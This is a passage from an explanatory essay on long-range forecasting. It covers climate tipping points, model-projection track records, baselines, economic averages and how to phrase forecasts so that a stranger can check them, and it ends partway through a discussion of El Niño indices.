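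Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, tried to calculate when the collapse would happen. They relied on the fact that systems approaching the simplest kind of threshold recover more and more slowly from disturbances, so random fluctuations grow larger and each month becomes more like the one before. Continuous measurements of the circulation began only in 2004, so they used the sea-surface temperature south of Greenland from 1870 to 2020 as a stand-in, subtracting twice the global average to remove the effect of global warming.

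Let α be the rate at which a disturbance dies away, and σ the strength of the random disturbances. In their model

variance = σ² / (2α)

and α² falls in a straight line to zero at the tipping date. Suppose the approach to the threshold began in 1920 and the variance had doubled by 2020. Then α has halved and α² is down to a quarter. Three quarters of the fall took 100 years, so the rest will take 33, and the collapse comes in 2053. (These are invented numbers, to show how the method works.) If the variance had risen by 50 percent instead, the date would be 2100, and with a rise of 20 percent it would be 2247.

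Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen estimated from the real record that a collapse would come around the middle of the century if emissions continue on their current path. Press coverage in 2023, such as beSpacific's *Gulf stream could collapse as early as 2025*, gave the range as 2025 to 2095. The journal has since corrected Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's paper, which now gives a 95 percent range of 2037 to 2109.

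That range covers only the uncertainty that remains if the method's assumptions are true. In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data* (2024), Ben-Yami and colleagues questioned whether the approach to the threshold follows a simple path, whether one patch of ocean represents the whole circulation, and whether old temperature records, with their gaps and changing coverage, can reveal small changes in variance. When they applied the same method to other stand-ins for the circulation and other versions of the data, the tipping dates ran from 2050 to 8065. This can happen because, as in the invented figures above, a modest change in the measured variance can move the date by centuries.

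*Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found warning signals in a detailed climate model up to 250 years before a collapse, but detecting them took about 550 years of monitoring. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) simulated a collapse and found that the statistical signals depended on which years were analysed. It proposed instead monitoring the fresh water that the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic. By that measure, the real circulation is heading towards a tipping point, but the measure doesn't show when it will get there.

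By September 2026 the dispute had moved on to whether researchers had interpreted the statistical signals correctly. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, thinks the case for concern is getting stronger, because some current climate models show a collapse within two centuries as carbon dioxide rises. But he doubts that anyone can yet predict such events with useful certainty. In several models, the strength of the circulation shows no warning signal before it collapses, so even a perfect stand-in for it might give no warning. Greenhouse gases are also rising fast compared with the response of the deep ocean, so the signal may appear only after the point of no return. The circulation might stop in one region and continue in another. And nobody has observed a human-caused collapse, so researchers can't test the method on a past case.

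A forecast that "the AMOC will tip by 2060" would also be hard to settle. *Opportunities for Earth Observation to Inform Risk Management for Ocean Tipping Points* cites estimates that the circulation would take 15 to 300 years to collapse after passing the threshold. According to *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic*, researchers need at least 29 to 67 years of direct measurements to detect even a decline with 90 percent confidence, which means waiting until between 2033 and 2071. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change expects no collapse this century, but with only medium confidence. For now, a low but uncertain probability of collapse by 2100 seems much easier to defend than any particular year.

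Two signs of a possible threshold are a self-reinforcing feedback and evidence, from the past or from simulations, that the system has a second stable state. But many systems have no important threshold. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) cites a large analysis of field data in which researchers could rarely detect abrupt ecosystem responses to small changes in pressure.

### People change the rules

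People and other living things adapt, whereas air obeys the same physics whatever the forecast. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) counts adaptation among the core features of complex systems, meaning that the parts respond to their surroundings by changing their own rules of behaviour. When the rules change, a model fitted to the old ones goes wrong even if its data contain no errors.

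The standard example in economics is the Phillips curve. In 1958 A. W. Phillips showed that British wages had tended to rise faster when unemployment was low, using records going back to 1861. Two years later Samuelson and Solow drew a similar curve for American prices. They guessed that stable prices would go with unemployment of 5 to 6 percent, and that unemployment of 3 percent would bring inflation of 4 to 5 percent a year. The 1960s fitted the pattern. Between 1961 and 1969 US unemployment fell from 6.7 to 3.5 percent, and inflation rose from 1.0 to 5.5 percent. But in 1975 inflation was 9.1 percent, even though unemployment was 8.5 percent, high enough on the curve to stop prices rising.

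What the curve left out was expected inflation. A simple version that includes it is

inflation = expected inflation + b × (normal unemployment − actual unemployment)

where b is a positive number. Workers who expect prices to rise by 5 percent need a 5 percent raise just to stand still. While people expected little inflation, the first term stayed near zero and the simpler curve fitted without it. Once governments tolerated higher inflation, people came to expect it, and the whole curve moved up. Friedman and Phelps both gave this warning in the late 1960s, before the relationship broke down. In 1976 Robert Lucas made the general point that when a policy changes, people change how they make decisions, so a relationship measured under the old policy is a poor guide to the new one. Expectations weren't the whole story, since oil prices had jumped in 1973 and 1974, and Samuelson and Solow had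 themselves cautioned that the curve might shift.

A model may be leaving something out if it relies on a relationship that lasts only as long as people keep doing something that has become bad for them. It helps to check whether the relationship held under earlier policies or in other countries. A good explanation of the past is much weaker evidence. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a saying from economics that no theory can predict an economic crisis, but theories that explain one are everywhere.

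### Forecasts that change the outcome

People can respond to the forecast itself. In *Reflexivity and fragility*, Northcott (2022) uses "reflexivity" for cases where studying something influences it, and "fragility" for relationships that hold only intermittently or briefly. The Phillips curve was fragile, whether or not its publication contributed to its breakdown.

The stock market provides a rare measurement of reflexivity. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), McLean and Pontiff studied 97 company characteristics that earlier research had found to predict which shares would do well. They compared returns in the years the original researchers studied, the years between the end of that data and publication, and the years after publication. If a strategy based on one of these characteristics earned an extra 10 percent a year in the first period, it earned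 about 7.4 percent in the second and 4.2 percent in the third. The first drop can't come from publication, and McLean and Pontiff treat it as an upper limit on the effect of chance patterns in the original data. They attribute the second drop to investors who read the research and traded on it until much of the profit was gone.

The two effects are harder to separate in politics. *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization* describes how forecasts of violence could mislead once people act on them, because rebels may move to places where nobody expects them and a government may crack down on unrest that hasn't happened yet. Successful warnings also make forecasts harder to score. If a forecaster gives a famine a 70 percent chance and the forecast brings enough food aid to prevent it, the forecast will look wrong.

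A public forecast can be accurate even when people react to it, as Herbert Simon showed in 1954. Suppose a candidate would get 60 percent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but loses half a point for every point by which the published figure exceeds 50. A forecast of 60 percent would then reduce her vote to 55 percent, while a forecast of 56.7 percent would come true. Simon proved that such a forecast exists whenever the result varies with the forecast without sudden jumps. But finding it requires knowing how voters will react, which is usually harder than knowing how they would have voted. Before publishing, a forecaster should therefore ask who will read the forecast, what they could do about it, and whether the stated probability already allows for that.

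### Knowledge that nobody has yet

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued that no scientific method can predict one cause of failed forecasts, the growth of knowledge. He wrote that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could state next century's physics today would already know it, so it would not be a future discovery. Because the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, Popper concluded that no scientific method can predict the future course of history either.

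The argument is hard to fault when it concerns the content of a discovery. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and soon after thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Anyone forecasting in 1933 how a reactor would work would have had to think of the chain reaction first.

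The argument is much weaker against forecasts that don't specify what will be discovered. H. G. Wells imagined atomic power and atomic bombs in a 1914 novel without knowing how to make either. One good guess by a novelist isn't a method, but it shows that people can predict a discovery without making it themselves. A forecaster can estimate the chance that researchers will solve a given problem by a given date, or extend a trend in performance without naming the inventions that will sustain it. Such forecasts are logically possible, though they may still be bad.

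Popper's first premise is also a matter of degree. Everyone who will be over 40 in 2060 was born by 2020, and new knowledge can change their number only by changing how many die. Popper accepted that economists could test theories by predicting what would happen under stated conditions. His argument is strongest for long horizons and for subjects such as weapons, medicine and computing, where one discovery can change the answer. One sign that it applies to a forecast is that the forecaster can name an invention that would overturn the forecast and that people are already working on.

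### Before trusting a model's long-range output

Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, use the name "model-land" for the imaginary world in which a model is perfect. They suggest two ways out of it: testing the model repeatedly against new observations, and using expert judgment about what it omits. The first works well for tomorrow's weather. For a forecast about 2060, most of the tests will come too late, so judgment has to do more of the work. These checks cover the failures described above:

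1. Find out what the model has predicted correctly using data its builders had not seen. Count a good fit to the past as weak evidence.
2. Compare it with models that other teams built on different assumptions, and list any process that all of them leave out.
3. Be most suspicious of probabilities close to 0 or 100 percent.
4. Look for feedbacks that strengthen themselves and for sudden changes in the historical record. If there are any, don't extend a smooth trend past them or accept a precise date for the next one.
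5. For each relationship that depends on human behaviour, ask why people would continue to behave that way, and whether they did so under different policies.
6. State whether the forecast allows for how people will respond to it.
7. Name the discovery that would do the forecast most damage, and estimate the chance that someone makes it before the forecast comes due.

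## Choose a quantity that stays predictable

If no model can answer a question about the distant future, it often helps to ask a different question about the same system. For example, we can forecast that July will be warmer than January in Chicago, even though we can't forecast the temperature on a particular afternoon next July. The difference between the months depends on the tilt of the Earth, which hardly changes.

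### Why averages outlast details

Lorenz's doubling rule shows the same thing on a small scale. The two example sequences soon diverged, but both average 0.50 over their first 50 steps. Almost any other starting number gives the same long-run average, because the rule determines that average.

Climate is the average weather over decades, together with its usual spread. It depends mostly on outside influences such as greenhouse gases, the brightness of the sun and volcanic dust. Scientists measure these influences as forcing, the change they cause in the balance between the energy reaching the Earth and the energy leaving it, in watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air produces a forcing of about 3.7. While forcing changes slowly, a simple relation roughly holds:

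warming = R × (change in forcing / 3.7)

Here R is the warming the world has reached by the time a gradual rise has doubled carbon dioxide. If R is 1.8 °C and forcing grows by 0.4 watts per square metre each decade, the world warms by about 0.19 °C per decade. The weather on the day the calculation starts doesn't appear in it. This is why scientists can project the climate of 2050 although they can't forecast the weather of next month. (The relation would fail if the warming pushed some part of the system past a threshold.)

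The starting state still matters for a few years because the ocean changes slowly. During an El Niño, the tropical Pacific releases heat that raises temperatures worldwide for months. Carbon Brief's *State of the climate* (2026) had almost doubled its odds of a record-warm year by July 2026 because forecasts showed a stronger El Niño. The Korea Herald's *World crosses 2C warming threshold in November* (2026) reported that November 2026 was 2.05 °C warmer than the 1850–1900 average, making it the first month above 2 °C. This did not breach the Paris Agreement's 2 °C limit, because the agreement's goals refer to warming measured over decades.

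### Three sources of uncertainty

Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, used 15 climate models and three paths of future emissions to divide the uncertainty in temperature projections for this century into three parts. The first is natural variability, the fluctuation that would occur even if forcing stayed constant. The second is the difference between models' responses to the same forcing. The third is uncertainty about future emissions.

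Each source's share of the uncertainty changes with the horizon. For the average temperature of the first decade ahead, natural variability accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the uncertainty in most regions. By the fourth decade, differences between models are the largest source almost everywhere, and account for more than 70 percent at high latitudes. By the ninth, uncertainty about future emissions is the largest source over much of the globe, although model differences still matter more at high latitudes.

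Uncertainty about future emissions adds very little to the uncertainty in temperature forecasts for about the first 30 years, because different emissions paths take decades to produce clearly different temperatures. A forecaster can therefore say a good deal about temperatures in 2050, now 24 years away, without knowing which climate policies governments will adopt. Forecasts for 2100 depend much more on those policies.

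The size of the region matters because natural ups and downs in different places partly cancel in a global average. These invented figures, in °C, show the effect:

| Years ahead | Expected warming | Natural variability | Model differences | Emissions | Total uncertainty as a share of warming, globe | The same, small region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0 | 54% | 151% |
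| 40 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 24% | 43% |
| 90 | 1.8 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 39% | 42% |

The total is the square root of the sum of the squared components, and the last column triples natural variability. Relative to the expected change, the global projection is more precise 40 years ahead than 10, because the warming has grown by then and natural variability has not. After that, uncertainty about emissions makes the projection less precise again. Hawkins and Sutton found that the actual low point in relative uncertainty is about 40 years ahead for the globe and about 65 for the British Isles.

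They describe their method as simple. The 15 models don't cover the full range of plausible responses, and the analysis leaves out some feedbacks, such as changes in how much carbon the land and oceans absorb. They expect better estimates to change the numbers but not the overall pattern. An error that all the models share, like the ozone reactions missing from 1980s models, would not show up in any of the three shares.

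The pattern also depends on the quantity being predicted. Hawkins's *Quantifying the sources of uncertainty in projections of regional climate change* estimates that better models would reduce uncertainty more for temperature than for rainfall. Arctic sea ice has been harder to model than global temperature. According to RealClimate's *Model-Obs Comparisons* (2025), sea ice trends in successive generations of models went from "much too stable to about right". A model's good record on global temperature is therefore weak evidence that it can predict rainfall in a single valley.

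### How old projections turned out

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues checked that record in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020). They searched for old papers that gave both future temperatures and the carbon dioxide levels those temperatures were based on. They found 14 projections in 11 papers published between 1970 and 1993, and added one from each of the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the last published in 2001. They compared each of the 17 projections with five temperature records, from its publication until 2017 or until the projection ended, so the comparison left out temperatures the modelers already knew.

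A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95 percent range for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. By that test, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent as published, four showed too much warming, and three showed too little.

They then asked how much each model warmed for a given amount of forcing. This means turning the relation above around:

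R = 3.7 × (warming / change in forcing)

They calculated R for each model from its own assumed forcing, and for the real world from estimates of actual forcing. On this test, 14 of the 17 were consistent with the real-world value.

The best-known case is a 1988 paper in which James Hansen and colleagues at NASA presented three scenarios and called Scenario B "perhaps the most plausible". Scenario B had 54 percent more warming than occurred, but its forcing grew 27 percent faster than the real forcing, mainly because Hansen's team expected more methane and halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model warmed roughly 21 percent too much for a given forcing, which is within the uncertainty of the comparison.

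The correction can also count against a projection. A 1970 projection by J. M. Mitchell matched the observed warming almost perfectly but failed the second test. Like several models of its time, it did not account for how slowly the ocean warms, so it responded too strongly to forcing. It also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made its forcing too low and cancelled the first error.

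The seventeen projections amount to fewer than seventeen independent tests, because three came from the same 1988 model, two came from one 1981 paper, and the researchers judged all of them against the warming of one planet over overlapping decades. A projection is also more likely to count as consistent when the comparison is vague or noisy. The skill score that Hausfather and colleagues calculated is a better measure. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a projection no better than predicting no change. The average was 0.69, so the projections' errors were typically about 31 percent as large as those of a no-change forecast.

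### When the correction is fair

When actual forcing differs from what a projection assumed, the correction estimates the temperature the model would have projected from the actual forcing. Hausfather and colleagues argue that climate modellers can't be expected to predict economic growth, new technology and human behaviour. The correction is fair if the aim is to test whether a model gets the physics right.

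Correcting a forecast for actual emissions would be generous, because it grades the forecast as if the forecaster had known decades of future emissions. An engineer designing a sea wall in 1988 needed to know how warm the world would become, and Scenario B's 54 percent error would have misled her whatever its cause.

Green, Soon and Armstrong (2013) insist in *Evidence-Based Forecasting for Climate Change* that the IPCC's projections are forecasts. They counted 127 uses of "forecast", "predict" and related words in the IPCC's 2007 report, and they note that decision makers use the projections as forecasts. That is a good reason to publish both the uncorrected result, 10 of 17, for people who needed the temperature, and the corrected result, 14 of 17, for people judging the models. A projection should be corrected only if its assumptions were stated in advance, as they were for all 17. Otherwise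 forecasters could blame any miss on a condition they had never mentioned.

### The heat since 2023

In Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, Hausfather checked three later generations of models against temperatures up to 2025. Models run around 2004 closely match the warming since 1970. Those from around 2011 warm about 10 percent too fast, and those from around 2020 about 25 percent too fast, because some of them respond too strongly to carbon dioxide.

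Most of that period had already passed when modellers ran these models, so a good match is partly a fit to the past. The more recent years are a tougher test, and for those years the models made the opposite error, predicting too little warming. The world warmed by about 0.4 °C per decade over the 15 years to 2025. Observed trends that start after about 2004 exceed nearly the whole range of the 2004 models, and the observed trend over the latest 18 years exceeds nearly the whole range of the 2011 models.

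But fifteen years is short enough for natural variability to distort a trend. This period began with a La Niña, the cool counterpart of El Niño, and included a strong El Niño near its end. Between 1998 and 2012, warming seemed to have slowed, and people asked whether the models predicted too much of it. Much of the gap between models and observations later disappeared, partly because scientists corrected for the switch from ships to buoys in measuring sea temperatures.

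In the January 2026 edition of Carbon Brief's series, Hausfather (2026) reports that forecasts made at the start of 2023 for that year's temperature were notably low. He attributes the heat of 2023 to 2025 to rising greenhouse gases, less of the sulphur pollution that reflects sunlight, El Niño and a peak in the sun's activity. The research group Berkeley Earth put the odds of greenhouse gases and natural variability alone producing such a warm spell below one in 100. Still, at 1.44 °C above the pre-industrial average, 2025 was very close to the average of the 2020 models. All three years were above the IPCC's central projection, which gives less weight to models that warm too fast, but they generally stayed within its range.

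Part of the jump was temporary. Berkeley Earth's *July 2026 Temperature Update* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 the natural variability behind the heat of 2023 and 2024 had faded and the 12-month average was close to its long-term trend, with the next El Niño starting to push it up. Hausfather thinks that human activity now warms the world by about 0.27 °C per decade and that it is too early to know how much of the faster recent rate will last. Starting from 1.44 °C in 2025, warming would reach about 2.1 °C by 2050 at 0.27 °C per decade, or about 2.4 °C at 0.4 °C per decade.

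### The no-change objection

Green, Armstrong and Soon (2009), in *Validity of Climate Change Forecasting for Public Policy Decision Making*, objected that nobody had shown official projections to be better than assuming no change. They used each year's global temperature from 1850 onwards as the forecast for every later year up to a century ahead. The average error was only 0.18 °C for forecasts 20 years ahead and 0.24 °C for forecasts 50 years ahead. They doubted that even a perfect forecast would have helped policymakers much.

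They then tested the IPCC's 1992 projection of 0.03 °C of warming per year. Starting from 1991, the projection was about as accurate over the next 17 years as a forecast of no change. When they started from each year in turn, its errors were 16 percent smaller than those of the no-change forecast. The projection did worse against a satellite record from the University of Alabama in Huntsville. Its errors were almost twice as large as those of the no-change forecast when they started from 1991, and 5 percent smaller when they used every starting year.

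The no-change baseline's large advantage came from applying the same 0.03 °C per year to the period from 1851 to 1975, where the errors were more than seven times those of no change. Green and colleagues argued that a scientist in 1850 could have noticed industrialisation and projected rapid warming. But the IPCC's rate was for a world in which greenhouse gases were rising quickly, so errors from a period when they rose slowly don't refute it. Carbon dioxide rose by only about 15 parts per million between 1900 and 1940, according to *Time series forecasting for global temperature*, a forum post from 2014, compared with about 2 parts per million every year after 1990, which is about five times as fast.

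Temperatures since then provide a fairer test. The IPCC's forecast of 0.3 °C per decade is more accurate than a no-change forecast if the world warms by more than 0.15 °C per decade. Spencer (2026), a critic of climate models, reports in *Surface Air Temperature Trends, Climate Models vs Observations, 1979-2025* that two of the main records show warming of 0.205 °C per decade. At that rate the world would have warmed by 0.7 °C between 1991 and 2025. The IPCC's figure gives 1.0 °C, so its error is 0.3 °C, compared with 0.7 °C for the no-change forecast. Hausfather and colleagues also found that the forcing assumed in the 1990 report grew 55 percent faster than the real forcing. Dividing 0.3 by 1.55 to correct for this gives 0.19 °C per decade, very close to the observed rate.

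Unlike many of their opponents, Green and colleagues also made a forecast that anyone can check. They predicted that every year for the rest of the century would be within 0.5 °C of 2008. In the current version of the Hadley record they used, 2008 was about 0.8 °C above the late-nineteenth-century average. Hausfather gives 1.41 °C for 2025 in the same record and higher values for 2023 and 2024, so the forecast failed in all three years.

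In 2007 Armstrong challenged Al Gore, the former US vice president, to bet on whether a forecast of no change in temperature or one of warming at the IPCC's rate would be more accurate from 2008 to 2017. Halfway through, the no-change forecast's total error was 14 percent smaller than the other's, according to the Alabama satellite record. But warming of 0.02 °C per year is only 0.1 °C in five years, and one El Niño can add about as much. Temperature was a good quantity to choose, but the period was too short. Green, Soon and Armstrong partly conceded this when they wrote that random variation could determine the outcome of such a bet.

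They were right to demand a baseline, but some baselines are harder to beat than a forecast of no change. They report that Fildes and Kourentzes (2011) tested six inexpensive ways of extrapolating past temperatures, and that all six were more accurate than the IPCC's rate over the 20 years to 2007. Anyone who offers a long-range climate projection should show that it is more accurate than a forecast that continues the past trend, as well as one of no change.

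### Averages with no outside driver

Economists have no equivalent of forcing, which an outsider can estimate and which largely determines the average. They can still hope that good and bad years will cancel out, but whether that happens depends on how the quantity changes over time.

Suppose economic growth varies by about 3 percentage points from year to year, and each year is independent of the last. The typical error in forecasting average growth over n years is then 3/√n points. Now suppose an interest rate moves up or down at random by about 1 point a year, with no tendency to return to any level. The typical error in forecasting its average over n years is roughly √(n/3) points, which grows with n.

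| Years averaged | Error in average growth (points) | Error in average interest rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 25 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 4.1 |

Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested both kinds of quantity on about 150 years of data. They had 136 series covering 10 variables, with between 7 and 18 countries for each. They fitted six simple models to the first 48 years of a series, forecast the average of the next 10, 25 and 50 years, moved forward one year and repeated the exercise. Each forecast was a range that should contain the actual average 68 percent of the time. For three of the models, the typical (median) series gave these results:

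| Kind of series | What the model assumes | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to an average, such as growth or inflation | Years are independent | 50% | 42% | 27% |
| Returns to an average | Each year partly resembles the last | 70% | 66% | 54% |
| Wanders, such as interest or exchange rates | Years are independent | 13% | 9% | 4% |
| Wanders | Changes are random and last | 70% | 72% | 78% |

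The rows that assume independence show how risky the 3/√n rule is. Bad years come in runs, so they cancel less than the rule implies, and its ranges are too narrow. For interest rates, ranges that should have been right two times in three were right about one time in eight.

Lunsford and West conclude that reasonably calibrated models exist for averages over 10 and 25 years, but that no one model suits every variable. They found no model they could recommend for 50-year averages. Results for individual series varied widely around the 78 percent in the last row, and a quarter of them were at 44 percent or below. The evidence at 50 years is also limited, because 150 years of data allow only about two non-overlapping 50-year tests. Most of the countries are also rich, and they went through the same world wars and financial crises.

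A range can also be too wide to be useful, even if it usually contains the outcome. When Lunsford and West applied the wandering model to series that return to an average, its 10-year ranges contained the outcome 95 percent of the time, but they were typically more than six times as wide as the simplest model's.

So a forecaster should find out why a quantity changes slowly, or what sustains its trend, before relying on it. National borders change slowly because strong governments and treaties protect them. Global temperature has a persistent trend because carbon dioxide accumulates in the air. Even such a trend can change speed. Robert Rohde, Berkeley Earth's chief scientist, said in PBS's *Scientists say another hot year is a warning shot* (2026) that the last three years did not fit the straight line of the previous 50. If the cause of a trend is unknown, it is safer to treat the quantity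 as one that wanders and to give a range that widens with time.

### From a detail to an average

Every way of making a quantity more predictable discards something that somebody may have wanted to know:

| Change | Hard to predict | Easier to predict | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer period | The high in Seville on 15 July 2050 | The average July high there, 2041–2060 | Which days and years are hot |
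| Larger area | Warming in Seville | Warming in southern Europe | Differences between coast, city and mountains |
| Total instead of event | Whether a river floods in 2040 | The number of floods, 2031–2050 | When they come, and whether two come together |
| Slower quantity | Economic growth next year | Average growth over 25 years | Booms and recessions |
| Stated condition | Global warming by 2090 | Warming by 2090 on a given path of emissions | Any claim about which path the world will take |

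Forecasting a total over many years can greatly reduce the relative error. If a river floods twice a year on average, and the floods are independent, next year's count will typically differ from the average by about 1.4, or 71 percent. The 20-year total will typically differ from 40 by about 6, or 16 percent. But if new dams change the average, the forecast of the total will be wrong too.

To choose among these changes, a forecaster can work through the following steps:

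1. Write down the decision that the forecast should inform, and the detail it seems to require.
2. Ask what will determine that detail on the target date. If it is the system's present state, compare the horizon with the time that small errors take to grow. If it is an outside influence, find out how well anyone can predict that influence.
3. Make one change from the table. Then forecast the new quantity from several dates in the past, using only what people knew at the time, and compare the errors with those of a baseline.
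4. Stop at the first quantity for which the forecast clearly beats the baseline. A broader average would give up more detail for little benefit.
5. Check that the quantity still helps with the decision. A hospital in Seville can't plan its wards from the average temperature of the planet.

If the average doesn't help, the forecaster can sometimes use it to estimate the chance of a specific event. Suppose daily July highs in a city average 33 °C and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 °C. A July day then has about a 4 percent chance of exceeding 40 °C. If the average rises by 2 °C and the spread stays the same, the chance becomes about 11 percent, or roughly three such days each July instead of one. The hospital still doesn't know which days they will be, but it can decide how many beds to add. The assumption that the spread stays the same is a separate forecast that needs its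 own test.

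## Write the claim so that a stranger can settle it

Once forecasters have chosen something predictable, such as the average July high in Seville, they have to write a claim about it that somebody else can grade. The grader may read it in 2050 and be unable to ask what the forecaster meant. Muehlhauser had this problem when he tried to judge forecasts from the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, and he spends much of his 2019 review explaining why he learned so little.

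He found a few studies that had graded large collections of forecasts made ten years or more ahead, but they all had serious limitations. So he commissioned another, with a target of at least 400 old forecasts, from researchers who had been unusually open about their methods in earlier work, but its results were hard to learn from too.

### Why old forecasts were hard to grade

Many forecasts were too vague. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988", with no accuracy score to define "reliable". Another from the same year was that there would be "wide access" to a central data store at some time between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so, as Muehlhauser points out, the forecast came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users. A third was that there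 would be "high-IQ machines" by 2000, and he asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count. Some vague forecasts can still be settled, because every reasonable reading gives the same answer.

Some precise forecasts were hard to grade because the data were missing or inconsistent. In 1967 forecasters expected about 232 million Americans to be 14 or older in 2000. The two sources the graders found disagreed substantially, and one counted only people 15 or older. A 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would pass a million people by 2000. The graders found figures only for other years, so they had to do some guessing.

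The graders also had to decide what kind of claim each forecast made. According to Muehlhauser's notes, the commissioned study treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that NASA's deep-space stations would have in 1985, but the stations already had them in 1972, so the study marked the forecast wrong by 13 years. A 1978 forecast that 55.2 percent of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be employed in 1990 also counted as a failure, because the share had reached 55 percent in 1985. The true figure for 1990 was 58.5 percent, so Muehlhauser thinks it more reasonable to call the forecast nearly correct. Some forecasts don't predict a first occurrence, such as one that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000.

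Most forecasters also gave no degree of confidence, or only a word such as "likely", and their forecasts rarely had a baseline for comparison. Tetlock built one into his earlier study of political experts by listing the possible answers in advance. If a country's borders can stay the same, expand or contract, someone who picks at random will be right one time in three, and an expert should do better.

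The forecasters also had little reason to be precise. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known long-range studies ever went back to check them. His review lists these problems but doesn't measure how common each one is. Forecasters can prevent most of them by writing more down at the start, though he warns that making a vague expectation precise can take a lot of skill and effort.

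### The parts of a claim

A claim that a stranger can settle has up to seven parts:

1. The quantity, meaning what someone will count or measure, and in what units.
2. The place or group it covers. The number of cities with a million people depends on whether suburbs belong to the city.
3. The threshold that separates yes from no, including what happens if the result lands exactly on it.
4. The date, and whether the claim must be true on that date, at some time before it, or throughout a period.
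5. The source that decides, and which edition of it, because statisticians revise old figures.
6. Any conditions. If a claim applies only on a certain path of emissions, that path needs its own threshold, date and source.
7. A fallback, in case the source disappears or changes its methods.

Forecasters should use few conditions, because a claim is void if its condition fails. If the condition has a 20 percent chance of being met, there is an 80 percent chance that nobody will grade the forecast.

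The fallback matters more as the horizon gets longer. Over 25 years an agency may close a weather station, redefine unemployment or stop publishing a table. The simplest fallback is a second source. If that source might disappear too, the forecaster can name someone to choose a replacement, or state that the claim will be void if both sources are gone.

### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts use the clairvoyance test to check whether a claim is worded clearly enough. They imagine a woman who can see the whole future, including every thermometer reading and official table, but can't read minds. The claim passes if she can answer yes or no without asking what you meant.

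Take the sentence "Seville will be dangerously hot by mid-century". The table adds one part at a time, along with the question she would still have to ask. (The numbers only illustrate the method.)

| Part added | Wording so far | Her next question |
|---|---|---|
| None | Seville will be dangerously hot by mid-century. | What are you measuring? |
| Quantity | Seville will have many days of 40 °C or more by mid-century. | Where in Seville? |
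| Place | Seville airport will have many days of 40 °C or more by mid-century. | How many is "many"? |
| Threshold | Seville airport will have at least 300 days of 40 °C or more in a decade by mid-century. | Which decade? |
| Date | Seville airport will have at least 300 days of 40 °C or more from 2041 to 2050. | Whose readings count? |
| Source | The same, by the daily highs that Spain's weather agency, AEMET, lists on 1 March 2051. | Does this depend on emissions? |
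| Conditions | The same, whatever path emissions take. | What if AEMET closes the station? |
| Fallback | The same. If the airport station closes or moves, the nearest AEMET station with a complete record replaces it from that day. | None so far |

She might still find a gap if she looked harder. Suppose the thermometer breaks for ten days in July 2046. The forecaster could add a rule to leave missing days out of the total, or to use the fallback station's readings for them. Ten missing readings could change the answer if the total were 295 hot days, but not if it were 210 or 390. The forecaster can reasonably stop adding rules when the remaining gaps could matter only in a very close result.

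The final claim no longer mentions danger. Whether hot days kill people also depends on air conditioning, hospitals and the age of the population, which the claim doesn't cover, so a forecaster who cares about deaths will need other questions as well.

### The strongest El Niño on record

In 2026, scientists with excellent data made forecasts very much like "This will be the strongest El Niño on record". In early December, whether they were right still depended on what a person meant by the claim, even though it sounds much more precise than "Seville will be dangerously hot".

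Hausfather (2026), in *The Strongest El Niño Ever*, combined 667 runs of 14 forecasting models in July. He measured El Niño's strength by the Niño 3.4 index, which is how much warmer than normal the sea surface is in a long rectangle of the equatorial Pacific. The median run peaked at 3.6 °C, above the record of 2.75 °C set in 2015–16. About 91 percent of the runs broke that record.

The whole ocean is warming, however, so a high reading in that rectangle may partly reflect the long-term trend. On 1 February 2026 the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) officially adopted a measure meant to separate the two, the Relative Oceanic Niño Index. Timofeyeva (2026), in *Public Information Statement 26-05*, gives the recipe. For each month,

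relative index = k × (Niño 3.4 anomaly − average anomaly across the tropics)

An anomaly is a departure from the normal temperature, and the tropics here are the area between 20°N and 20°S. The factor k scales the difference between the two anomalies so that it varies as much as the old index. NOAA then averages three months at a time. Suppose, hypothetically, that the rectangle is 2.8 °C warmer than normal, the tropics as a whole are 0.9 °C warmer, and k is 1.1. The relative index for that month is 1.1 × (2.8 − 0.9), or about 2.1 °C.

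NOAA had good reason to switch, because the relative index more closely follows the changes in tropical rainfall that disturb weather elsewhere. Michelle L'Heureux, who leads NOAA's El Niño team, described the old index as "increasingly misaligned" with the atmosphere in an email quoted by PreventionWeb, and the weather services of Australia and New Zealand had already switched. The choice of index can affect whether a winter counts as a La Niña, as it did for 2024–25 and 2025–26, which were both La Niñas by the relative index but neutral by the old one.

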